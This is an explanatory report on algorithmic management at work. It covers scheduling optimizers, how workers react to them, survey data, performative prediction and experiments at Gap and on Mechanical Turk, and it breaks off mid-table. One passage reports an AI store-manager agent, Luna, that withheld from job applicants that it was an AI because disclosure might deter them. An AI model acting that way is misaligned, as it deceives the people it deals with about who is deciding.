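# How People React to AI Management Decisions, and Why Optimizing Systems Miss It

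## What these systems decide and how people can respond

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate or pay workers, with or without a human approving each decision. Research on it grew rapidly after a 2015 study of Uber drivers, according to *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Parliament. The practice has since spread to warehouses, shops, factories and hospitals. The term covers simple software, such as a fixed rule that gives the next order to the nearest driver, as well as more advanced AI, such as a language model that interviews job applicants.

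Much of this software consists of optimizers, systems that choose the decision that scores best on a stated objective, such as labor cost or delivery time. They usually score decisions as if people will keep working as they did before, but often people don't. They may slow down, find a way around the rule, leave or organize, and sometimes they like the new arrangement and work better under it. The evidence is mixed on how large these responses are and whether software could take account of them.

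### One rota and what came after it

A hypothetical supermarket has 30 hourly staff who earn $20 an hour. Every Thursday night, a scheduling program reads the sales forecast, the staff's contracts and stated availability, and the labor budget, then searches for the rota that covers the forecast demand at the lowest wage bill. One week it cuts the Tuesday afternoon shift and moves some of those hours to Saturday evening, which reduces the total by 30 hours a week. The store manager has ten minutes to review the new rota and approves it.

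The saving of $600 a week is the decision's first-order effect, meaning its effect if everyone goes on behaving as before. But the staff react to the rota. One cashier had built her child care around Tuesdays, and she quits within a month. Hiring and training a replacement costs $3,000. Two others start calling in sick on Saturdays, and the manager fills the gaps with six hours of overtime at $30 an hour, or $180 a week. This cuts the saving to $420 a week, and the store needs about seven weeks of it to pay for replacing the cashier.

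The staff's response was a second-order social reaction, which is a change in people's behavior caused by a decision or by how it was made. How it was made matters because the staff might have been happy with the same rota if the manager had asked them first. The reaction can also be beneficial, as when a student who wanted Saturday hours turns up early and stays for years.

Some losses look like people's reactions to a system's decisions but come from missing soft information, which is what managers know about people and tasks that nobody has recorded in the data. Suppose everyone in a store knows that the delivery truck comes on Tuesday afternoons, but the program's data don't include this. Wednesday's shelves will be half empty even if the staff are happy, and an employer looking only at Wednesday's sales could easily blame morale.

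### The kinds of system

De Micheli and colleagues classify these systems by who makes the final decision. In "AI-assisted" management, a manager uses information from a dashboard and decides alone. "AI-augmented" systems propose decisions for a manager to approve, as in the supermarket, and "AI-automated" systems act with little or no human involvement. The researchers find that most of the systems in European companies are AI-assisted or AI-augmented.

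Even a proposal can become an order in practice. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use such systems, five of whom worked under software that schedules, allocates or recommends. In all five cases, the software's output had become the default, and departing from it needed a justification. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appears, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." Five interviews cannot show how common this is, but a busy manager is enough to make it happen.

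**Shift scheduling.** These programs use demand forecasts, contract hours and staff availability to produce a rota, which a manager usually approves. They mostly optimize for the employer's needs. CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, lists coverage rules, predicted demand and cost ceilings as what most systems encode. It also says that employers face no technical barrier to including preferred hours or minimum rest in the objective, and that some systems in healthcare and education already do something similar.

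**Task assignment and dispatch.** A dispatch system matches orders with free workers to cut waiting or travel time, using the workers' locations and sometimes customer ratings. Delivery platforms make these matches too quickly for a person to approve each one. Stores work more slowly. Walmart (2025) described a tool that ranks and recommends tasks for overnight stocking crews, and said team leads now spend 30 minutes planning a shift instead of 90. That figure is an early estimate by team leads and store managers, and it doesn't measure how the stocking crews reacted to the new instructions.

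**Monitoring and rating.** These systems use clock-ins, scans, location, keystrokes, calls and customer scores to produce a rating, a target or a warning. Many only measure people against a standard that someone else has set, usually for speed or attendance, so strictly speaking they don't optimize anything. A human usually gets involved late, when someone is about to lose money or a job over a bad score. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, compared monitoring with automated scheduling and task allocation, and found that monitoring was the most consistently associated with poor health and well-being. In jobs that were already a strain, monitoring was associated with more exhaustion and less engagement, while automated scheduling was associated, if anything, with slightly less harm. These are correlations, and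 employers may monitor most closely where the work was already hard.

**Resource allocation.** This software decides where to send people, vehicles, machines or money based on demand in different places, aiming to increase throughput or reduce delays or costs. A planner or operations manager typically approves the result. Amazon, for instance, has an agent that recommends to warehouse operators where to move people before a bottleneck forms. Public bodies allocate services in a similar way, but the people who react may be residents or parents, who do not appear in personnel records.

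**Language-model agents that manage.** *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes a "manager agent", which would have to take a vague goal from a human, break it into interdependent tasks, assign them to people or other AI systems, monitor progress, revise the plan and report back. Such an agent can take in almost anything that someone can put into words, including information that a scheduling program has no field for. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) describes an experiment in which 21 language models assigned projects to either an AI system or a human worker, given how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the work.

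Andon Labs, a safety startup, has an AI agent running a shop in San Francisco. It gave the agent, Luna, which is built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lease, $100,000 and the instruction to make a profit. Luna works through security cameras, email, a phone line and a company card. It hired the staff, though Andon Labs formally employs them. In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Luna had written the attendance policy itself, then lost track of it until people at the lab told it to look. Those people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A co-founder thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

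When hiring, Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It explained that putting this in a job listing would "likely deter good applicants." Luna had predicted a second-order reaction, though nobody had written one into its objective, and used that prediction as a reason not to disclose.

### How people respond, and what the records show

The most private response is a loss of trust. The supermarket's staff stop believing that the rota is fair, and they read the next one with that in mind. They may not act on this. If they do, they often put in less effort. They stock the shelf a little later and less neatly, and nobody stays on to help the evening crew.

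Gaming means meeting or exploiting a system's rules in ways that defeat their purpose. A supermarket worker could game the scheduler by marking every Saturday as unavailable even when they could work. An override is a decision by a manager or worker to depart from what the software recommends. A crew member at a restaurant chain told Lee and colleagues that when someone comes in to check whether they are following the system, they comply for a while and then go back to doing what they want. A supply-chain analyst in the same study complained that people who ignore the output break the plan for everyone else. Both may well be right, since an override can fix a bad plan (as with the delivery truck on Tuesday) or ruin a good one.

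Quitting is still an individual act, though one resignation can give others the idea. Complaining involves at least one other person. The same crew member missed the contact with managers that the software had replaced, and wondered why one colleague was always at the bar. Explaining any single shift would not answer that question, because it is about a pattern over many weeks. Workers with a union may have a formal way to complain. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about 38% of the union members it surveyed have a contract with at least one clause on such systems, most commonly a duty to notify workers. Workers can go further by striking together or by protesting in public, which brings in customers, residents and politicians.

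An employer's ordinary data capture some of these responses much better than others. Published measurements of how long responses take to appear in the data are hard to find, so the timings below are inferences from how each kind of record is created.

| Response | What ordinary records hold | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | Nothing, unless the employer runs a survey | At the next survey, perhaps months later |
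| Lower effort | Output, where someone counts it per person | Within days in a warehouse; in service or care work, maybe never |
| Gaming | Apparent compliance, or even good performance | When somebody audits |
| Override | Edits inside the software; informal swaps leave no trace | At once or never |
| Quitting | A date and sometimes a stated reason | Weeks or months after the decision |
| Complaint | Formal grievances, without the grumbling before them | On filing |
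| Strike | Hours and output lost | On the day, or when the union gives notice |
| Public protest | Press coverage and letters, outside personnel data | Once it is public |

Lateness and absence are the exception, since employers log them promptly and exactly. Fortune (2026) reported that Target, Walmart and Amazon all run attendance systems based on points. But these systems record the points against the worker, even when the schedule led to the absence. If the two people who call in sick on Saturdays are reacting to the rota, they will look unreliable in the data, and the rota will still appear to save $600.

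The other rows have the same problem. When the cashier resigns, the file records her leaving date, but by then the program has issued several more rotas, and any of them might have been the cause. CEPS makes the broader point that administrative data alone cannot show what workers prefer or whether they think a decision is fair, so somebody has to ask them.

### How common the systems are

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), published by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, draws on a survey of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. The survey covered 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one of these uses, compared with 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy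 and 40% in Japan.

American firms also use far more of these tools at once. In the OECD survey, 76% of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often have three to five. The gap is widest for intrusive tools. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports from the same survey that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations; De Micheli and colleagues put the European share at 6%.

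These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad, as the OECD notes. A firm counts if it uses software to record working time, even if only one department uses it. Surveys of workers produce lower figures. Eurofound interviewed over 36,600 people face to face in 35 countries in 2024 and published the figures in October 2026. Among employees in the EU, 19% said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that 24% of workers receive their schedules automatically and 21% receive their tasks that way.

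Two EU-wide surveys of nearly the same population, taken at about the same time, put automated scheduling at 10% and at 24%. Differences in wording probably explain much of this gap, but other estimates differ too. De Micheli and colleagues, who had early access to Eurofound's data, found that algorithmic management influences the work of 42.3% of EU workers. Eurofound's three shares could add up to that only if hardly anybody was subject to two functions at once, so the two figures presumably count different things. A separate EU survey of workplaces found that only 14.5% used such systems. Denmark ranks highest in the EU in one survey of workers, at 70%, and below average in another, at 47%. It seems safe to say that a substantial minority of European employees have software making or shaping some decision that a supervisor used to make, and that most large American firms use it somewhere,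 but more exact estimates depend on the survey question.

The OECD also asked firms without such tools why they had none. Cost was the most common reason in every country, and staff resistance came second in Japan and the four European countries. So at least some employers consider how people will react when they decide whether to buy the software, even if the software doesn't account for those reactions in any of the rotas it produces.

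## Why people react, and why an optimizer does not see it

Economists and psychologists have explained why a person works less or gets angry after a management decision, such as a new rota. Sociologists have tried to explain why a hundred people with the same grievance may all walk out or all stay. Most of this research is older than management software, but it describes consequences that a scheduling program leaves out.

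### Effort as a gift

The sociologist George Homans spent six months observing ten young women at a New England utility company. They recorded customers' payments on ledger cards, and the company expected 300 cards an hour from each of them. Anyone slower got a mild rebuke. The ten women averaged 353. Working faster earned them no extra money, since they all had the same hourly wage and a promotion usually brought more responsibility at the same pay.

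The two fastest women posted almost 440 cards an hour when the company required only 300, yet the company did not raise the standard. Akerlof (1982) pointed out in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* that standard economics could not easily explain this. A worker who dislikes extra effort should stop at 300. If she likes it, the firm could raise her personal minimum without losing her to another job.

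Akerlof explains work above the minimum as a gift to the firm. The firm gives something back, such as higher wages than the workers could earn elsewhere or leniency toward those who struggle. Norms about a fair day's work determine how much each side gives. The exchange is also partly collective, because workers care about each other. Two of the women managed only 306 and 308 cards an hour, and a higher standard would have put pressure on them. The faster women could easily have seen that pressure as the firm's failure to return their own gift. Homans reported that the women may already have held back their output a couple of years earlier, when they were on bad terms with a former division head.

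His figures allow a rough estimate of how a higher standard could have changed output. Five of the ten worked at between 306 and 333 cards an hour. If a program had raised the standard to 340 and only those five had sped up to meet it, the group's output would have risen from 3,530 cards an hour to 3,643. If all ten had taken offense and worked at exactly 340, it would have fallen to 3,400. The program could not have predicted which would happen from the speed records alone.

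Ten people at one company are thin evidence for a theory of labor markets, and Akerlof conceded that some more complicated standard model might also fit. *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006) describes later field experiments that tested the idea directly. Some workers doing data entry for a university library or door-to-door fundraising got an unexpected gift from the employer. Their effort was considerably higher in the first few hours, but the effect did not last. One generous gesture probably won't earn an employer permanent goodwill, but these results don't show how long resentment lasts after a mean one.

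### How the decision was made

Procedural justice is people's judgment of how fairly a decision was made, as distinct from what they got from it. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who started this line of research in the 1970s, identified two ways people can have a say in a decision. They can present their case before it is made, or they can help make it.

Others have since added to the list, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) summarize in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*. People think a procedure is fair if the decision-maker is consistent, has no personal stake, uses accurate information, allows corrections, considers everybody's interests and behaves ethically. A clear explanation and respectful treatment also help. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) use a shorter version, in which a fair process is consistent, accurate,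 unbiased and open to people's input.

Scheduling software does well on some of these and badly on others. It applies the same rules to everyone, which many human managers don't. But it may have no information about a cashier's child care, and if the manager has only ten minutes to approve the rota, nobody has much chance to add it. So there is no general reason to expect people to find software less fair than a manager, because their reaction depends on which part of fairness was lacking before.

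Brockner and Wiesenfeld's main finding was that the procedure usually mattered most when the outcome was bad. They looked at 45 independent samples, from laboratory experiments to surveys about layoffs and pay freezes. In one experiment, Jerald Greenberg gave people clerical work and paid some of them unfairly. He also varied whether the method of judging their work was valid and whether the experimenter treated them considerately. People stole the most money when unfair pay came with an unfair procedure.

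The pattern held in German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples as well as in American ones. But the review did not estimate the average size of the effect, because the studies measured such different reactions. Its table lists only studies that found a significant interaction, so it does not show how often researchers looked for one and found nothing.

If the pattern is right, a chain that tries out automated scheduling in a good year, when most people get the hours they want, will find that hardly anybody minds how the program decides. The same program could anger many people in the first bad quarter, when it starts cutting hours. So an employer can't estimate the harm from an unfair procedure once and assume it is the same for every decision.

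### Leaving or speaking up

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described exit and voice as two ways unhappy people can respond. Exit means leaving, as when a worker quits or a customer goes to another shop. Voice means trying to change things from inside, by complaining, organizing or protesting. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

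Exits are easy to count, but the count reveals little about what went wrong, while a complaint usually includes a reason. Exits can also reduce the number of complaints, because the people who care most about a problem are often among the first to leave if they have a better option. The supermarket cashier who quit might have told the manager that Wednesdays would suit her just as well as Tuesdays. Once she has left, the store gets fewer complaints about the rota, and a manager could mistake this for acceptance.

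Voice also works only if someone can act on the complaint. If a supervisor answers every complaint by saying the system made the rota, complaining looks pointless and people have more reason to leave. Pay also affects whether people complain or leave. Akerlof mentions a referee's suggestion that good employers may attract more union organizing, because discontented workers there would have trouble finding an equally good job. If so, the same unpopular program might produce resignations at a firm that pays badly and grievances at one that pays well. If the second firm tracked only turnover, it would conclude that the program works fine.

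### Joining when others join

Strikes and protests are harder to predict than resignations because each person's decision depends on what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. The threshold depends on what the person stands to gain and lose. Joining a small strike is riskier than joining a large one, so Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it.

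His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but it works equally well for a walkout. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 walks out alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have gone. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would walk out and nobody would follow.

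The average threshold is 49.5 in the first group and 49.51 in the second. No staff survey could detect that difference, yet everyone in the first group is absent from work and only one person in the second is. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." A quiet workforce may be content, or it may lack only the one person whose action would have led the others to follow.

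In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried this with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25. When the thresholds are close together, almost nobody joins. As they spread out, the number of joiners rises gradually to about six out of 100, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

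Luck plays a part too. Suppose a retail chain has many stores with 100 staff each, all hired at random from a population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. By Granovetter's arithmetic, 37% of the stores will have nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody will go first. Another 14% will have exactly one person with a threshold of 0 and nobody with a threshold of 1. So in about half the stores, at most one person walks out. If the staff of one store all walk out and those of another don't, the two managers may have acted no differently.

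Real people are unlikely to follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, repeated the simulations with a little randomness, so that people sometimes joined slightly before their threshold and sometimes held back after it. This made the group much less sensitive to one missing threshold, because somebody would usually fill the gap by chance. The same randomness could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first. On their account, small differences between groups matter less than Granovetter's example suggests, but the absence of an obvious ringleader is little reassurance to an employer. Both papers study simulated groups, and Granovetter's did not test the model on real ones.

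### What the optimizer maximizes

In all four accounts, people's behavior depends on the decision, but a standard optimizer treats that behavior as fixed. Let *a* be a decision, *b* people's behavior, and V(a, b) the employer's payoff. The optimizer looks for the *a* that maximizes V(a, b₀), where b₀ is people's behavior in the past data. The payoff the employer actually receives is V(a, b(a)), where b(a) is how people behave once they have seen the decision.

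Suppose a firm has 100 workers on $20 an hour, and each has ten hours of paid slack a week, or time on the clock with no assigned task. They use it to catch up, help each other or have a coffee. If a program cuts *x* of these hours per worker, the firm saves 2,000*x* dollars a week. But workers react by quitting, calling in sick and working more slowly, which costs the firm 250*x*² dollars a week. This cost grows faster as more hours are cut, because workers hardly miss the first hour but miss each further hour more than the last.

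| Hours cut per worker | Saving | Cost of reactions | Net result per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 8 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $25,000 | –$5,000 |

Cutting four hours is the best choice, with a net gain of $4,000 a week. Cutting a fifth would save another $2,000 but cost another $2,250. An optimizer that leaves out reactions uses only the "Saving" column, so it counts every extra hour cut as a $2,000 gain. It therefore cuts all ten hours and forecasts a gain of $20,000, when the actual result is a loss of $5,000.

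The firm may not correct this even after the bills come in. Suppose it updates the program by entering the $25,000 a week as a fixed cost. This is an easy mistake, since the money goes on recruitment, overtime and sick pay, and nobody labels it as a result of the cuts. The program now maximizes 2,000x – 25,000, and the best *x* is still 10. It forecasts a loss of $5,000, which is what happens, so the program looks well calibrated and nobody has a reason to change it.

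Other ways of interpreting the same bills also fail to find the best cut, which is four hours. If the firm attributes a flat $2,500 in costs to each hour cut, the program calculates that every cut loses money and restores all ten hours, and the reactions stop. If the program then updates on only the latest weeks, cutting appears to add no costs, so it cuts all ten hours again. To find the best cut, someone would have to know how the cost changes between zero and ten hours, but the firm has never tried a cut in that range.

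### Stable and optimal decisions

Computer scientists call this problem "performative prediction", meaning that acting on a prediction changes the outcome it was about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, which makes default more likely.

In their framework, θ stands for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that arise when an organization uses it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever θ is. Perdomo and colleagues instead judge each model by its average error on the data that it helps to produce, which they call performative risk:

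PR(θ) = the average of loss(Z; θ), with Z taken from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that the data produced by using a stable predictor can never show that it was the wrong choice. In the slack-hours example, cutting ten hours is stable, while cutting four is optimal but not stable. If the firm started by cutting four hours and treated the $4,000 cost of reactions as fixed, the program would increase the cut to ten.

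Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), explains that testing whether a model is stable requires only data from that model. Proving that it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative, each on the data that the alternative would have produced, and a firm normally has data only from the model it used.

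Retraining sometimes helps. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which we can adapt to a training course. Suppose 70% of trainees would pass if their managers had no useful forecast. Managers give more help to people they expect to pass, so every 10 points of forecast above 50% adds 2.5 points to the pass rate. A model trained on old data forecasts 70%, and 75% pass. After retraining, it forecasts 75%, and a little over 76% pass. With further retraining, the forecast soon settles just below 77%, where it matches the actual pass rate.

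That is the stable forecast, and it is accurate, but it isn't optimal. If the objective is to minimize squared error, the best forecast is 90%, even though only 80% of the trainees then pass. The inflated forecast raises the pass rate from 77% to 80%, which makes results easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the ten-point exaggeration adds. "Optimal" here means only the best score on the stated objective, and one way to improve that score is to change how people perform.

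Repeated retraining can also make things steadily worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that it can lead to a stable choice that is the worst one available. The paper's example is abstract, but it resembles Akerlof's gift exchange. Suppose a firm chooses how well to treat its staff, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the staff return goodwill equal to three quarters of that number. The firm's payoff is treatment times goodwill, minus the cost of the treatment, which is half its square.

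At full generosity, the firm gives treatment of 10, gets goodwill of 7.5 and earns 25. A program that assumes goodwill will stay at 7.5 calculates that cutting treatment to 7.5 would raise the payoff to about 28. The firm makes the cut, but goodwill drops to 5.6 and the payoff is 14. On the new data the best treatment appears to be 5.6, and after that 4.2. Treatment and goodwill both shrink toward zero, where the firm earns nothing. Each cut would have raised the payoff if goodwill had stayed at the level in the latest data. If staff had responded with less than half a point of goodwill per point of treatment, giving nothing would have been the most profitable policy, and the program's cuts would have led the firm to it.

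Whether retraining is good enough therefore depends on how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges quickly if the loss function is well behaved and reactions are mild enough, and that under related conditions the stable and optimal models are close together. Miller and colleagues replied that this guarantee of closeness can be too loose to be useful, and that the organization has to anticipate reactions instead of retraining after they happen. Some algorithms do this, but they need some estimate of how people will respond.

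### Four ways that reactions drop out

The slack-hours program went wrong because its formula had no term for reactions. Sometimes such an omission is the whole problem. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) describe a company that assigns time slots for the water cooler, with waiting time as the only measure. Waiting times fall, but people no longer run into each other there, so they collaborate less, and morale and trust can fall too. Nokhiz and colleagues trace such omissions to ignorance, error or a preference for short-term goals, and propose adding the missing harms and benefits to the objective as weighted terms. Some critics of employers think firms know about the harm and accept it. If so, the objective already reflects what the firm wants, and its workers want something else.

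Adding a term for morale achieves little if the data can't be used to measure it. The records described earlier miss lost trust and most informal complaints, and even perfect records can mislead because they usually come from a time when managers made the decisions. A sensible manager cuts hours only when the team can bear it. A program that learns from this history will find that cuts rarely caused trouble, because the manager avoided the cuts that would have. It will then recommend cutting everyone's hours. The firm with ten slack hours has a related problem, since it has only seen what happens at zero and at ten.

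Some reactions are in both the objective and the data but come too late to affect the decision. If the slack-hours firm cuts all ten hours and people take eight weeks to react, it saves $20,000 a week for those eight weeks, or $160,000 in total. From week nine it loses $5,000 a week, which wipes out the savings after another 32 weeks. A two-month pilot would look like a success, and a manager who changed jobs after eight months would leave while the cut still showed a net gain. An optimizer that plans one week at a time will never count the later losses against the cut.

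The basic theory of performative prediction has a similar gap. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it has no memory, so people react to each model as if it were the first they had met. Under that assumption, the tenth unfair rota provokes the same response as the first, which seems unlikely because workers remember how they have been treated. Some later versions of the theory include a state that carries over from one decision to the next, which brings them closer to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the long-run results of its actions.

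Collective and abrupt reactions are the hardest to handle. The convergence results of Perdomo and colleagues assume a fixed limit on how much the data can shift when the model changes slightly. Granovetter's crowd violates this assumption, because a decision that annoys one person slightly more, and so lowers one threshold from 2 to 1, increases the number of strikers from one to 100. Historical data provide little warning of such jumps. A firm could cut slack at 50 sites, see one person walk out at each, and fit a model that predicts one walkout per site, then see 100 people walk out at a later site.

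The software can also cause jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that they are common wherever an organization acts on a cut-off. If a company dismisses everyone with an attendance score below 60, raising the cut-off to 61 leaves most staff unaffected, but a few more people lose their jobs. Most earlier proofs about retraining assumed that such jumps don't happen.

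These causes can occur together, but knowing which ones apply helps a firm choose a remedy. A longer planning horizon won't help a firm that never recorded the reaction, and better records of individual mood may not reveal how close a group is to a strike.

### When people react to the software's authority

Besides reacting to what the software decides or how it decides, people may work differently simply because software is deciding. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modeled this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An employer has several possible projects and doesn't know which is best. A worker can find out, but only by making an effort. An AI finds out with probability E, at no extra cost. The worker's favorite project is good for the employer but not the best. Whichever of the two has authority chooses the project if they know the payoffs, and otherwise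 accepts the other's recommendation.

When the AI has authority, the worker's research matters only if the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 – E. The worker therefore raises effort e until (1 – E)b = g′(e), where b is what the worker gains from their favorite project and g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. A better AI makes the left side smaller, so effort falls. If the worker has authority, the condition becomes (1 – βE)b = g′(e), where β is a number up to 1 that measures how much the worker likes the employer's favorite project compared with their own. Effort is higher than under the AI's authority unless the worker likes both projects equally (β = 1), but it still falls as the AI improves, because the AI serves as a backup.

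With the simplest effort cost in the paper, the loss can be large. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the employer and the worker's favorite is worth 80. Without AI, the worker always does the research and the employer gets 80. If the employer gives authority to an AI that finds the best project half the time, the worker's effort drops by half and the employer gets 70. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time before the employer is back to 80, and at 90% the employer gets about 91. Leaving the worker in charge, with the 50% AI as an adviser, gives the employer about 71 if β is 0.6. In this example, the firm should either wait for a much better AI or do without one.

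Athey and colleagues conclude from this that a firm might deliberately use an AI that is less reliable than it could be, so that people keep paying attention. It might even want an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the worker dislikes enough to do the research and overrule it. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) applies this idea to hiring. A manager who prefers applicants like himself would have to read every application to argue against an unbiased AI's choices. But he might still hire the people he prefers, and if the firm lets the AI overrule him, he has less reason to read the applications.

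This is theory without data, and it covers a narrow kind of reaction. The model assumes that the worker never quits, so authority can affect only the worker's effort. It also has only one worker, while in most workplaces people respond to each other's effort too.

Knowledge at Wharton describes a model by Xienan Cheng, Mustafa Dogan and Pinar Yildirim that also accounts for colleagues. Work passes along a team from one person to the next, and each can tell whether the previous step went well. If one person shirks, those further along give up too, and the fear of causing this keeps everyone working. An AI in the chain never gives up, so the project depends less on any one person's effort. Shirking becomes more tempting, and the firm has to pay more to prevent it. In the model, the firm can do best by leaving some AI capacity unused and keeping humans in the middle of the chain, where they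 watch others and are watched themselves. Wages rise for people in the early and middle stages, even if the AI does none of their tasks. A program that chose which job to automate by comparing salaries would count the wage it saved but not those raises.

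## What reactions cost: experiments on schedules, pay cuts and labor disputes

To measure what a reaction costs, researchers need two similar groups of workers whom an employer has treated differently. Firms seldom create such groups, because they usually change a schedule or pay rate for everyone at once. The exceptions include an experiment at a clothing chain, pay cuts on a website for small tasks, and two labor disputes. People made most of these decisions, so the results are evidence about the size of reactions in general, not about whether software provokes more of them.

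### Steadier schedules at Gap

In 2015 the clothing chain Gap scheduled its store staff much as the hypothetical supermarket did. Headquarters turned a sales forecast into a budget of labor hours for each store, and a program divided those hours among the staff according to their stated availability. Shifts changed from day to day and week to week. When a manager went over budget, the whole district got an email with that store highlighted in red.

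Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, tested whether steadier schedules would help or hurt the business. Their experiment ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores adopted a package of changes and nine did not. Williams, Lambert and colleagues, in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, an earlier report on the same experiment, list five parts:

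- Staff could swap shifts through an app without going through a manager, and managers could post extra shifts there.
- Each store set standard start and end times.
- Managers tried to give each person the same days and times every week.
- A core group of part-timers got an informal promise of at least 20 hours a week.
- Thirteen of the 19 stores got one or two extra people for four hours a day, at times when the researchers expected more staff to raise sales.

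Gap left the scheduling program as it was. Managers carried out the package mostly by overriding some or all of what the program produced.

Productivity, measured as sales per hour of labor, rose by 5.1%, as sales rose by 3.3% and labor hours fell by 1.8%. These figures count every store assigned to the package, however closely its manager followed it. Schedules became only a little steadier. With the package, 41% of shifts still started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the posted time, compared with 46% without it. The earlier report had put the increase in median sales at 7%, so the size of the gain seems to depend a good deal on the estimation method.

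Kesavan and colleagues think staff put in more effort and found it easier to work their scheduled hours. Some managers said people arrived on time more often because they now took the same bus every day. Another manager said that under erratic schedules people did "just enough to not get fired." Experienced staff also became less likely to leave. Williams and colleagues report that the average person who quit had 10.8 months less experience than before, while the turnover rate did not change. A firm that tracked only the rate would have concluded that the package had no effect on quitting.

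Part of the gain probably had nothing to do with how people felt. The program treated workers as interchangeable, while managers who overrode it could use soft information, for example by putting a good cashier on the till at a busy time. This would have helped even if the staff had been indifferent to their schedules. The experiment can't separate this effect from effort or retention, because each treatment store made several changes at once. It also can't cleanly isolate the effect of extra staffing, because the researchers picked the 13 stores that got it for their sales potential and not at random. Total labor hours fell, though, so the increase in sales did not come simply from having more staff overall.

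The experiment has other limits. It covered only 28 stores, and three of the 19 were not randomly assigned because they had already helped develop the package. Gap also paid for some of the research. From October 2015, Gap told all its American stores, including the comparison stores, to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they began. The 5.1% is therefore the effect of four or five further changes, and the value of the first two remains unknown.

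The productivity gain also did not bring a general gain in pay. The core group got more hours, but the average part-timer did not, and about half of the part-timers who answered a survey at the end wanted more hours. Staff in the treatment stores did get more say in their schedules. In the same survey, 75% reported some input into which days they worked, compared with 66% in the other stores.

A program that minimized labor costs would have counted the extra staffing as an expense of about $31,200 but left out the higher sales, because it treated forecast sales as fixed. Williams and colleagues describe how this can become a cycle in which erratic schedules reduce a store's sales, the lower figure feeds into next year's forecast, and headquarters then allots the store fewer hours. The forecast may be accurate every year, so this is a possible real-world example of the stable but poor outcomes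 in the theory of performative prediction.

Customer traffic explained only 30% of the weekly variation in payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed deliveries and promotions at short notice and sent executives on visits. One store spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never took place. Some people at headquarters attributed managers' complaints about the program to "emotional scheduling," an idea that software vendors had promoted.

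### Pay cuts for strangers

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small tasks for pay, usually without knowing or speaking to whoever is paying them. They can leave a task for another at any time. People should be more likely to care only about pay here than in any other labor market.

For *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, Chen and Horton machine-translated paragraphs from *The Wealth of Nations* into Dutch and blurred the text. They paid workers in an online labor market 10 cents each to type out three paragraphs. They then offered most of the workers a fourth paragraph for 3 cents, and varied what they said about the cut.

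| Offer for the fourth paragraph | Workers | Share who typed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents, as before | 23 | 74% |
| 3 cents, no reason given | 17 | 41% |
| 3 cents, after a question about what would be fair | 24 | 33% |
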